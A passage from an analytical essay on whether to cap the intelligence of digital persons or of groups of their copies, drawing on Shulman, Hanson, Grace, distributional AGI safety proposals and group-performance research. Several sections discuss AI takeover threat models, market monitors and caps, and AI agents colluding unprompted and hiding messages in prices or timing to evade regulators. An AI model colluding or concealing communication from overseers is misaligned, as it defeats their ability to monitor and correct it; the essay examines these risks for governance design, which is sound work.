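Specialisation is the biggest problem for Shulman's groups. If a group keeps replacing its workers with copies of one saved state, it preserves their loyalty but loses the skills they have learned since that state was saved. There may be no easy way to merge specialised copies into one mind with all their skills. Suppose one copy scores 95 at surgery and 40 at engineering, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 70 at both. A group that used only one version would choose the third, which has the best average, but it would score 25 points lower on each job than the specialist. A group that kept both specialists would do better work, but it would have two sets of values to test and monitor.

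Greater loyalty might also make human minds worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly. Hanson expected this because genetic and cultural evolution have long been adapting them to strongly loyal teams.

He also thought that property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains more easily. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not produce enough food, yet they kept farming without being devoted to a superorganism. Digital persons would have the further advantage of being able to agree to the terms of a copy's life before making it. The copy would start with certain resources, and its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. This system would favour people who accepted such terms peacefully, which requires much less than complete loyalty. Society would need property rights anyway, to protect digital persons from theft and enslavement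 by copies of other people, and applying them among copies of the same person would take little extra effort.

Hanson conceded that copies of one trained person filling a whole range of jobs would find it somewhat easier to agree on values and to coordinate. He thought this might make organisations somewhat larger than they are now, but saw no reason for them to grow to the scale of a civilisation.

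A comment on Hanson's post adds that it matters which values the copies share. Copies who all put the individual first would have identical values, but each would still try to save itself even if that harmed the others. A superorganism needs members who value its needs above their own lives.

### How much of the danger remains

Hanson's reply makes it seem much less likely that one lineage of copies would take over the economy. Different jobs need different skills, and copies could become disloyal each time they are trained for a new speciality. Shulman's method of saving new states after training is a partial answer, since a group could keep its best surgeon and its best engineer as separate templates. The amount of testing would then depend more on the number of specialities than on the number of workers. A force of 10,000 copies with 50 specialities would need 50 sets of tests, still far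 fewer than an army of 10,000 different people would need.

Contracts are a good substitute for loyalty in ordinary business, but not in a conspiracy. An employer can sue a worker who breaks a contract to design a bridge, but a coup leader cannot ask a court to enforce a promise to help seize the parliament. Two hostile states may have no court above them. Shulman lists political action among the activities for which groups cannot rely on legal methods of coordination. Loyal copies would therefore have their greatest advantage over contract workers in the cases that a security law has to consider.

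A group could also be dangerous without reaching the size of a civilisation. The somewhat larger organisations and teams of copies that Hanson accepts might be able to overthrow a government, particularly if their members thought quickly and nobody could persuade any of them to inform on the rest. But sameness is also a weakness, since an argument or a bribe that won over one fresh copy would probably win over all of them.

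These considerations are hard to weigh against each other because the dispute rests on economic theory and comparisons with evolution. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, let alone observed thousands of copies at work. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) mentions Hanson's work on a world of trillions of AIs but still describes such a world as fairly underexplored.

A law that capped only individuals would stop a group from breeding members above the limit, but would leave the rest of Shulman's methods legal. Its supporters have to hope that digital persons will be too expensive to run in large numbers, or that copies will quarrel with each other about as much as other people do.

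The two arguments for a group ceiling also support different laws. The argument from person-years applies to any large group, including a research field whose members publish their results and disagree about most of them. Shulman's argument applies to even moderately large groups of copies with the same tested loyalties. It gives a government a better reason to act, because such a group lacks the rivals, dissenters and informers who make large human organisations tolerable. But Shulman's argument does not justify limiting a hospital or a university merely because its combined ability is great.

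Any group ceiling would also face the problem Shulman raises with national bans, which is that countries that adopted it would fall behind those that did not. Applying it everywhere might require a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency would need officers who could keep up with the groups they policed. Shulman suspects that rules on emulations would be hard to enforce without emulated police, who might themselves have to form superorganisms to keep their values stable. A group ceiling strict enough to prevent superorganisms might therefore have to exempt these police.

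## The case for capping neither

People already live beside firms and governments that can out-plan, out-research and outspend any individual, and they mostly tolerate it. A society could take the same attitude to digital persons and cap neither individuals nor groups. It would then rely on the things that restrain powerful organisations today, such as competition, courts and employees who refuse to break the law. But some of these restraints may depend on facts about human beings that would not hold for software.

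### Why corporations have not taken over

According to the standard argument for AI risk, advanced AI systems will probably pursue goals, most of those goals would be disastrous for humans, and the systems will be capable enough to take control of the future. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace tested this argument by replacing the AI systems with corporations, and found that little else had to change. Corporations pursue goals, a company that cares only about revenue may be useful for a time and then do blatant harm, and a large company is far more capable than any individual. Yet people do not generally expect corporations to wipe out humanity.

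One could answer that corporations consist of humans who can rein them in, or that they are not clever or united enough to be so dangerous. Grace replies that the original argument should then include those conditions. Supporters of a cap on digital persons likewise have to explain what makes a brilliant mind or a large team of copies worse than a company, beyond the ability to outthink us.

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* suggests that people cope with companies more competent than themselves by keeping track of which ones are trustworthy and making them compete for business. A digital person who managed pensions better than any human would likewise need clients, and those clients could leave.

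Grace also doubts that individual intelligence brings much power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century. By the estimates Grace cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. She expects a somewhat superhuman mind to get a larger share of what society produces, but not to have private technology better than everyone else's.

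If Grace is right, a cap on individual intelligence would prevent little harm from minds moderately above the human level. Her evidence is weaker for much larger gaps, because it comes from differences between humans. It also doesn't show that groups are safe. She thinks AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over. She also thinks society-sized achievements require something the size of a society. Ten thousand copies of an expert are closer to that size than one genius is.

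Grace also thinks it plausible that AI systems will receive no wages and have fewer legal rights than humans, which would slow their rise. Digital persons with full rights could earn wages, own property and vote, so they would not be slowed in this way.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, worry less about companies than about AI because a corporation has no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. It employs relatively few people, who only partly share its aims and lose a lot of effort in coordinating. A firm of digital persons might escape both limits by copying a few like-minded employees. People's tolerance of present-day firms is therefore a reason to doubt that ability alone is the danger, but it does not show that firms of digital persons would be equally tolerable.

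### Governing roles and markets

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that human intelligence has always been collective. It attributes each earlier leap in intelligence to a new way of joining minds together. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy.

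Evans and colleagues find something similar inside reasoning models, AI systems that work through a problem in text before they answer. These models produce internal debates in which different perspectives question and check one another. By amplifying the debates, the researchers showed that the debates account for the models' advantage on hard reasoning tasks. The debating grew when training rewarded only accuracy, though nobody had trained the models to do it.

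Evans and colleagues conclude that fear of one titanic mind leads to policies against something that may never exist. But they also find that the debate happens within a single model, which makes their conclusion less certain. A digital person with enough hardware to hold a large, skilful debate in her head would seem much like a titanic mind to anyone trying to outwit her.

Their practical proposal does not depend on that prediction. They would govern AI through roles and institutions, as in a courtroom, where the judge, attorneys and jury have fixed duties and whether they carry them out matters more than who they are. Governments would also need their own AI systems to check those of companies and of other branches of government. A labour department's system might audit an employer's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's system might review the executive branch's risk assessments.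 Without such systems, financial regulators would have to rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to investigate collusion between AI trading platforms. Applied to digital persons, this approach would leave ability unlimited but require anyone powerful to answer to someone else of comparable ability.

However, copying complicates the courtroom analogy. We can ignore who the judge and attorneys in a trial are only because they are different people. If copies of one lawyer prosecuted, defended and judged a case, the trial would be worthless even though every role was filled. Conflict-of-interest rules would have to treat recent copies of the same person much as they now treat close relatives, or more strictly.

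Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, think artificial general intelligence may first appear in a network of lesser agents, before any single system can do everything humans routinely do. In their example of a financial report, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse the trends, and a coordinator combines the results. None of them could have produced the report alone. A cap on individual intelligence would not limit such a network.

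They would therefore regulate the market where the agents meet. Agents would trade in a partly closed system, with monitored gates between it and the internet, banks and critical infrastructure. Each would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner, as would any agent it helped to create. A tamper-proof ledger would record what agents did and why. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent overseer found it had acted maliciously or negligently.

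Prices would regulate some of what agents do. An agent adding text to a widely searched database would pay a high fee if 95 per cent of the text repeated what was already there, because the repetition makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. The fee would be low if the contribution was new and verifiable. Circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or halt trading if transactions suddenly surged or one group began to monopolise resources.

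Tomašev and colleagues add three more layers of protection, since any one could fail. Individual agents would have to meet safety standards before they could trade. Trained overseers with automated tools would look for clusters of agents that had begun to work as a stable "intelligence core". They would keep their exact thresholds secret so that agents could not stay just below them. The third layer, outside the market, would consist of liability law, compulsory standards, insurance priced by risk and measures to stop any group from accumulating too much power or computing capacity. This approach is attractive because regulators may find visible transactions easier to control than the hidden reasoning of a single mind.

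The scheme only partly supports the case for capping neither, because it includes what amounts to a group ceiling that applies only in an emergency. If a group's abilities rose suddenly, automatic controls would quarantine its members and ration their computing power. Tomašev and colleagues call these measures dynamic capability caps.

Some of the safeguards would also be objectionable if the agents were persons. Confining them to a closed market would be a kind of imprisonment, letting an overseer stop an agent would allow detention without trial, and inspecting an agent's reasoning would mean reading a person's thoughts. Registered identities, deposits, insurance and transaction records are easier to defend, because human professionals and firms already accept versions of them.

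In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) build on this work with a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalised and how evidence is recorded. It is meant to make obeying the rules each agent's most profitable choice. They stress that agents who behave well in isolation can drift into collusion when they deal with one another. In market experiments, AI agents have divided up products without being instructed to. Agents can also hide messages in prices, timing or product descriptions. The risk of collusion is a good reason to regulate how groups behave as well as test their members, but hidden messages might help a group evade the regulation. Copies of one person would be especially hard to catch, since that person could invent and memorise a code before being copied.

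### Whether the restraints on firms would last

Arbital describes several pressures that keep large human firms in check, including rivals of the same size, larger alliances, governments, public opinion and trading partners they depend on. Firms of digital persons could face all of these too, as long as none grew much faster than the others. Copying makes that hard to guarantee, because a digital firm with spare hardware could multiply its staff before a competition authority had opened an investigation. Rivalry would probably survive if many owners controlled the hardware, and antitrust law could help keep ownership dispersed.

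Firms and regulators now think at the same human speed, but that would not last without a speed cap. A government could restore some balance by employing digital regulators who ran as fast as the people they supervised. That would be expensive, since everyone would have to keep up with the fastest firm. Circuit breakers could delay a firm's dealings with the outside world, but they would not stop it from planning in private.

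Personal liability deters human executives because punishment falls on them and not only on the company. Arbital gives the example of a firm that assassinates a rival's chief executive. The people who took the greatest legal risks would receive only part of the benefit, so they would have a good reason not to try. Digital persons could also fear prison or the loss of their property, but such threats would mean little to a member of a superorganism.

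The law would then have to punish whoever made the copy or gave the order. Investigators could find that person by adapting the rule that Tomašev and colleagues propose for agents, which traces every new agent back to a legal owner. Since nobody should own a digital person, the record would have to name a responsible maker instead. Automatically punishing all copies of an offender would be unfair, because some may have separated from the offender years before the crime.

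*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out a restraint on institutions, which serve people partly because they need them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, so companies depend on people both to buy and to work. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them reasons to fund schools and extend political rights. A government that lives on oil revenue instead, as in a rentier state, can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and give less attention to everyone else.

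Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could make every government less dependent on its citizens by replacing human workers. Elections might continue, but citizens would have less to bargain with. Gradual improvements in AI would be enough to cause this, even if no AI seized power. Neither kind of cap would reliably prevent it, because AI workers of ordinary ability could replace humans if they were cheap enough.

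An economy of digital persons would still depend on persons, unlike the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. A government funded by taxes from digital workers would have reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Biological humans, though, might be in the position of citizens in a rentier state. Digital workers might also have little influence if copying had driven their wages down to the cost of their hardware, leaving them little to spend. A worker who ran on her employer's servers would be even worse off, because resigning could leave her with no hardware to run on. A right to move to other hardware would increase her bargaining power more than any limit on her employer's intelligence would.

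Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that stories of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes matters worse but none, such as resistance, that would slow the process down. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, he notes, as when a rumour of bankruptcy causes a run on a sound bank. Fear of losing control could therefore produce political movements and conflict long before anyone had lost it. This is plausible, and it gives opponents of caps some hope that society would correct its mistakes. But strikes work best when employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to help states predict and suppress unrest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a more useful test, which is whether people still have practical ways to contest or replace the systems they depend on. A society that capped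 neither individuals nor groups would have to protect those options while it still could.

### Staff who can refuse

Kulveit and colleagues note that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can question or refuse orders. AI officials whose makers controlled them successfully would not challenge authority out of personal conviction. Digital persons could, because an emulated soldier would have the same conscience as the human original and might refuse to fire on a crowd for the same reasons. This is probably the best reason to think that a society of digital persons would be safer than one that relied on obedient machines.

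The trouble is that employers could choose whom to copy, and might select for obedience, as Shulman's account of superorganisms suggests. Even without selection, copies would make secrets easier to keep. A commenter on the EA Forum version of Grace's essay, *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, observed that large corporate conspiracies tend to leak, whereas an AI has no such difficulty in coordinating with itself. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 employees, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is:

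0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000.

If the employees are copies who all decide the same way, the chance is 99 per cent. Real copies would fall in between. The comparison still shows that a workforce made up entirely of people with consciences can offer little protection if they all share the same conscience.

A government could respond by regulating who works together. It might limit each person's copies to a small share of the posts in an army, a police force or a company that handles dangerous technology. This would cap neither the intelligence of the staff nor the size of the organisation, and it would restore some of the disagreement that makes human organisations hard to use for crime. It would do less to prevent crimes by a small team, where a few loyal copies might be enough to carry out a plot.

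### The record of states

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, objects that companies are the wrong organisations to judge by. The governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any corporation. States have built large nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them many times. Some have seized enormous power and brought disaster to many people. Companies may look harmless partly because governments do not let them have nuclear weapons. In the comments, the essayist imagines another Earth where no organisation is larger than a family group, and where people ask us whether it is safe to form bigger ones. The essayist thinks it would be a mistake to tell them only about our experience with corporations.

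This is a serious problem for the argument from tolerance, since rivals, officials and voters all failed to prevent those disasters. But a ceiling on intelligence may not have helped. Nuclear missiles are dangerous because they are so destructive, and a less capable government might have handled them worse. Someone who would cap neither individuals nor groups can therefore accept everything the essay says about governments and conclude that the law should limit weapons, concentrated power and control of the police.

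But that answer depends on a government willing to limit itself. No state has yet ruled everyone or lasted for ever, though the essay considers it plausible, if not probable, that technology could change either fact. Digital persons might make both changes easier. A ruler with backups need not die, and a police force made up of the ruler's copies would have little reason to overthrow the original. The courts and regulators meant to restrain everyone else would then depend on the goodwill of a government that nobody could hold in check.

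## How far human groups surpass their best member

A cap on individual digital persons would also limit groups if no group could outperform its best member. A team might finish sooner than one member working alone, but its work would be no better than the cap already allowed. If groups often do outperform their best member, they offer an easy way round the cap, and the case for capping groups as well becomes stronger. Most of the evidence comes from human groups, whose gains depend on the task and on how members combine their efforts.

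### Repeated tries

The simplest way to pool is for everyone to attempt a problem separately and for the group to keep any attempt that works. If each of n independent tries has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, at least one of 1,000 tries will succeed about 63 per cent of the time, and it takes about 3,000 tries to raise that to 95 per cent. But defenders of the individual ceiling believe that minds below a certain quality have no chance of discovering some ideas, however many tries they make, much as no number of chimpanzees would discover calculus.

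A tiny chance of solving a problem is easy to mistake for no chance. If each person had an independent one-in-a-million chance, a group of 1,000 would fail 99.9 per cent of the time and might conclude that the problem was beyond human ability. A group of a million would solve it about 63 per cent of the time. If a society capped individual intelligence because certain discoveries seemed out of reach below the cap, a large enough population could still make them.

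Copies of one person would do worse than the formula suggests, because their tries would not be independent. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the original has a blind spot that makes the problem impossible for her and all her copies, and that otherwise each copy has a 0.002 chance of solving it. The average chance per try is still 0.001, but 1,000 copies would succeed only about 43 per cent of the time, and no number of copies could raise that above 50 per cent.

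### Voting and averaging

Repeated tries help only if someone can recognise the right answer. When nobody can, the members may vote. If 101 independent voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, far more often than any single member. But if one member were right 99 per cent of the time, the group would do better to let that person decide. If each voter were right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 2 per cent of the time.

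Averaging numerical estimates has similar benefits, and it shows how much shared errors cost. Let σ² be the variance of each person's error, a measure of how widely the estimates scatter around the truth, and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of the average of n estimates is then:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but the variance never falls below ρσ². If ρ is 0.5, for example, the average of any number of estimates is no more accurate than the average of two independent ones. Suppose one engineer's estimate of a bridge's cost is typically wrong by £10 million. The average of 10,000 independent estimates would be wrong by about £100,000, but with a correlation of 0.5 the error would stay above £7 million.

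Fresh copies of the same digital person tend to make the same mistakes, so an employer who wanted sound judgments from a team would do better to hire copies of several people than more copies of one.

Larger groups can even be less accurate. Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018) summarises a study by Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos of majority voting in groups that face mostly easy questions and a few surprisingly hard ones, which most members get wrong. The hard questions include elections with unexpected results and sudden turns in financial trends. Groups of moderate size did better than both individuals and large crowds.

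Suppose, for example, that 80 per cent of the questions are easy, and that each member gets 90 per cent of the easy questions right but only 40 per cent of the hard ones. One person then answers 80 per cent of all the questions correctly. A committee of five gets about 86 per cent right, because it makes fewer mistakes on the easy questions and still gets some of the hard ones right. A committee of 101 gets only about 80 per cent right, because it answers nearly all the easy questions correctly but gets nearly all the hard ones wrong.

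*Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (2014) models groups whose members draw on several sources of information, some of which lead them into the same errors. Accuracy rose steadily with group size in only a minority of the environments. In the others, a limited and often small group did best, because chance variation sometimes kept a small group from following misleading information that would have swayed a large one. An assembly of 10,000 copies might therefore make worse decisions than a small committee, though it could do far more work.

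### Dividing the work

Companies build airliners by dividing the work among specialists. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, sets a limit on how much time this can save. If n workers can share a fraction f of a job, and the rest has to proceed one step at a time, the job goes faster by a factor of:

1 / [(1 − f) + f/n]

When workers can share 95 per cent of a job, ten of them work about 7 times as fast as one, 100 about 17 times as fast, and 10,000 almost 20 times as fast. No number of workers can exceed 20 times the speed of one. A project that would take one expert 20 years would still take a team at least a year, because it contains a year of steps that must each wait for the one before. Real teams do worse, since these figures leave out the time they spend explaining things to one another.

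Amdahl's law concerns only time. Specialists can also build things together that none of them could build alone at any speed, though this gain might be smaller for digital persons than for humans. Someone who did not age could learn engine design, aerodynamics and electronics in turn and eventually design a whole airliner alone, though people might not want to wait that long.

### Groups against their best members

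Psychologists usually test whether groups surpass their best member by comparing each group with the same number of people working separately. Laughlin and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, gave individuals and groups of two to five people a code in which ten letters stood for ten numbers. On each trial they proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, then proposed a solution to part of the code and learned whether it was correct. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals, and they proposed more complex equations. Pairs did not beat the best individual, and groups of five did no better than groups of three. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, also found that groups of three outperformed the best individuals on a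 puzzle of this kind.

Groups do less well on some other puzzles. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, people tried to work out a hidden rule from the information they received. Groups of four did only as well as the second-best of four individuals at finding correct rules, but they matched the best individual at rejecting implausible ones. Discussion therefore seems to have helped them more with eliminating errors than with thinking of the right rule.

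A group may also do better in one respect and worse in another. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) compared how individuals and groups assigned students to rooms under rules such as keeping two particular students apart, with the task set at several levels of complexity. On complex versions, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one, but on simple versions they were not. The Computational Social Science Lab, in *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform*, explains that the groups' solutions got worse as the task became more complex, but that their gain in speed more than made up for it. These results give lawmakers concerned with security less reason to worry about a group's depth of thought than about how quickly it can act.

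The broadest comparison is *The Task Space* (Hu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,231 people worked alone, in threes or in sixes on 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity. This gave 120 combinations of task, complexity and group size. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 93 per cent of the combinations, but they beat the best of an equal number of individuals in only 26 per cent, and on five of the 20 tasks. The groups' results ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60 per cent better.

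When Hu and colleagues used the same kind of task as the room-assignment experiment, groups beat the average individual but not the best one. In a game of Whac-a-Mole, where players hit targets as they pop up, groups lost ground as the task became more complex. These findings cast doubt on *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), which concludes from the room-assignment experiment that teams almost always beat individual high achievers once tasks become more complex.

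The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether members could show that an answer was correct. Groups did better than the best individual at making words out of letters, because anyone can see whether a word is valid. They did not beat the best individual at writing advertisements, which also takes creativity, because they got caught up in discussing whether an advertisement was appealing. Moral reasoning was among the tasks on which groups did worst. Groups tended to do better when they could split a task into separate parts.

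A group that outperforms its best member may still waste some of its members' effort. When Hu and colleagues asked people to think of ways to categorise foods, groups produced on average 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Three people working at that individual's level without repeating one another would have produced three times as many, and six people would have produced six times as many.

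If these results carry over to digital persons, a team would most easily exceed a cap on individuals in fields like mathematics and software, where members can check one another's answers. It would gain much less in political strategy, where it may take years to find out whether a plan was good. This gives some support to capping only individuals, since a superior strategist is a large part of what people fear. But a team better than any individual at finding flaws in software could do great damage with ordinary strategy. The experiments also used short tasks that required little training, so they are a poor guide to research teams and governments whose members work together for years.

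### Whether groups have a general intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists attribute this to a general factor of intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups. If groups had one, a government could in principle give an organisation an intelligence test and cap its score.

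Their two studies involved 699 people in 192 groups of two to five. In one, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgments and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor explained 43 per cent of the variation in their scores, and the next explained only 18 per cent. In the other study, the figures were 44 and 20 per cent. When individuals are tested, a general factor typically explains between 30 and 50 per cent of the variation.

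Each group of three then played checkers against a computer. The group's collective intelligence score had a correlation of 0.52 with how well it played. The intelligence of its cleverest member had a correlation of only 0.13, too weak to distinguish from chance. Across both studies, groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions from pictures of people's eyes, and when a few people did not dominate the conversation.

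Woolley and colleagues compared groups with other groups, so their results do not show that any group outperformed what its best member could have done alone. They also do not show what would happen if every member were as able as the best human expert. The finding that the cleverest member's intelligence makes so little difference to a group therefore does not establish that capping individual intelligence would do little to restrain groups.

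Later researchers have disagreed about whether the factor exists. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for it. The way members worked together best predicted a group's score, followed by their individual skill. However, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that all 22 studies came from Woolley's research group, that only about half had been published, and that the analysis left out other teams' work, most of which reached different conclusions.

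An earlier review, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. Across eight pooled samples with 857 groups, the factor had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on a further task, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. The correlation for members' average IQ was even lower, at 0.06, but this figure came from only five samples, and about 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably. Three older meta-analyses had put the correlation between members' average IQ and group performance at about 0.28.

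Individual ability may matter much more than Woolley and colleagues found. Rowe and colleagues report that two of the critics, Bates and Gupta, attributed about 80 per cent of the differences in group scores to the members' IQs. In Rowe and colleagues' own study of 85 students in 29 groups, a model with two factors fitted the results better than a model with one. They also describe a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues in which a single factor appeared only on well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, and not on tasks involving planning, conflict or creativity.

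If Bates and Gupta are right, capping individual intelligence would restrain groups quite effectively, at least small groups working for an hour or two. But if Woolley and colleagues are right, teams with equally able members could differ greatly in what they achieve, and a cap would leave much of that difference untouched. The evidence is too thin to settle this, and it would be unwise to base a law on a test score that independent researchers have had trouble reproducing.

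### Teams in science and a game of chess

Research teams work together for longer, and they became steadily more common in the second half of the twentieth century, according to records of 19.9 million research papers and 2.1 million US patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000. Expensive equipment can't be the whole reason, because mathematics needs little of it and the share of mathematics papers with more than one author still rose from 19 to 57 per cent.

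Other scientists also cite team papers more often. In science and engineering, team papers received 1.7 times as many citations as single-author papers in 1955, and 2.1 times as many in 2000. In the 1950s the most cited papers were more likely to have a single author, but by the end of the century a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a single-author paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. Excluding self-citations reduces the advantage of teams by only about 5 to 10 per cent.

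These records can't show how often scientific teams surpass their best member, because nobody knows what the best scientist in each team would have written alone. Able scientists may attract more collaborators, and a paper with several authors has more people to promote it. Still, so many leading researchers probably wouldn't have chosen to work in teams that added nothing to their own abilities.

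Kasparov versus the World was a chess game played over the internet in 1999 between Garry Kasparov, then the top-rated player in the world, and more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Kasparov played white, which gave him the advantage of moving first. His opponents chose each move by plurality vote, so a move could be chosen without a majority. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

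Kasparov's win shows that a crowd of 50,000 could not beat the best individual in the world, but he was not on the team, so it does not show that the crowd played worse than its own best member. He wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game, which suggests that the team may have played better than most or all of its members could have done alone. A law capping everyone's chess ability at the level of the team's strongest player would have excluded Kasparov but permitted the team that gave him so much trouble.

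### Why more researchers may not mean faster progress

A large population of digital persons might have its greatest effect through research, since new technology could give it power over everyone else. Economic models usually assume that adding researchers always speeds up progress, though with diminishing returns. For example, the model in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the number of researchers to the power of three-quarters. At a given level of technology, 10,000 times as many researchers would make progress 10,000^0.75 = 1,000 times faster. On this assumption, enough researchers could achieve any rate of progress.

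In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. Trammell contrasts research with manufacturing. A firm that doubles everything that goes into making robots can make at least twice as many, but if it doubles its research staff, both halves may discover the same thing, and a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers speed up progress only as far as they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

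Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once. Trammell calls tools like this parallelization technology. In his model, the scarcer of research effort and parallelization technology limits progress. He thinks that researchers have usually been scarcer historically, but that parallelization technology could become scarcer if AI made researchers very plentiful.

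What happens then depends on how fast the technology for working in parallel improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, progress accelerates just as conventional models predict.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion in progress, but it takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

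Trammell does not claim to know which of these is most likely, and says hardly anyone has studied the question. Other economists expect rapid acceleration. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, which leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Trammell's bottleneck is harder to remove by automation alone, because even fully automated researchers would have to wait for one another's results.

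Although Trammell writes about AI systems, much of his argument applies to digital persons. He expects automated researchers to be easier to coordinate than humans, because new instances can start with the same knowledge, as copies of a trained scientist would. But he warns about shared biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. He thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because artificial neural networks are much easier to alter than human brains. An emulated brain might be harder to alter than an artificial network, and the person would have a right to refuse.

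If Trammell is right, a group of 10,000 digital researchers might gain little by growing to 100,000 but a great deal by dividing up its work better. The number of minds in a group would then be a poor measure of what it could discover. To find when extra researchers start to add little, he proposes giving the same well-defined problem to larger and larger teams of AI agents for a fixed period and observing when additional agents mostly repeat one another's work.

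## What teams of AI agents show about pooling ability

Trammell's experiment needs workers that a researcher can copy exactly, and AI agents are the only ones available. An agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in steps, for example by running code and reading the results. Thirty agents started from one model with the same instructions are equally able and begin with the same knowledge, much like fresh copies of a digital person.

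Teams of AI agents are an imperfect guide to teams of digital persons. An agent can process only a limited amount of text at a time, and it forgets each session unless it leaves notes. A team of agents may do well simply because it has more memory than one agent, which would matter less to digital persons with lasting memories. Agents also take many of their aims from their instructions, whereas copies of a person would keep that person's friendships, loyalties and fear of death. Most experiments last only a few hours or days, so they can't show what copies would be like after years in different jobs. They are better evidence of how discoveries and mistakes spread through a team than of whether digital persons would want to cooperate.

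It also matters what we compare the team with. Five agents will often get further in a day than one agent, but an employer could give the one agent five days instead. If it then did as well as the team, the team would only have saved time. If it still fell short, the team would have done something that none of its members could do alone, and a cap on individual intelligence would not have prevented that.

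### One budget divided among several agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of task, model and team design. They gave each team the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member had less computing power than an agent working alone. The tasks included web research, financial analysis, software repair and planning in a game. In some teams a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In others the agents talked directly to one another, or worked separately and combined their answers at the end.

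Teams with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent at financial analysis, which splits easily into separate questions. That increase would raise a score of 40 to about 72. Teams of every design did worse than a single agent at planning, because each step of a plan has to fit the steps before it. Their scores were between 39 and 70 per cent lower, and a 70 per cent drop would reduce a score of 40 to 12.

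Amdahl's law explains why a team might gain nothing on a serial task, but not why it would do worse. Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to communication. A single agent can see its whole history, whereas the members of a team must summarise what they know in messages, which uses up part of the budget and leaves out details. Mistakes can also spread. By their measure, teams whose members worked apart amplified errors 17.2 times, because nobody caught mistakes before they reached the final answer. A coordinator who checked the work kept this to 4.4 times.

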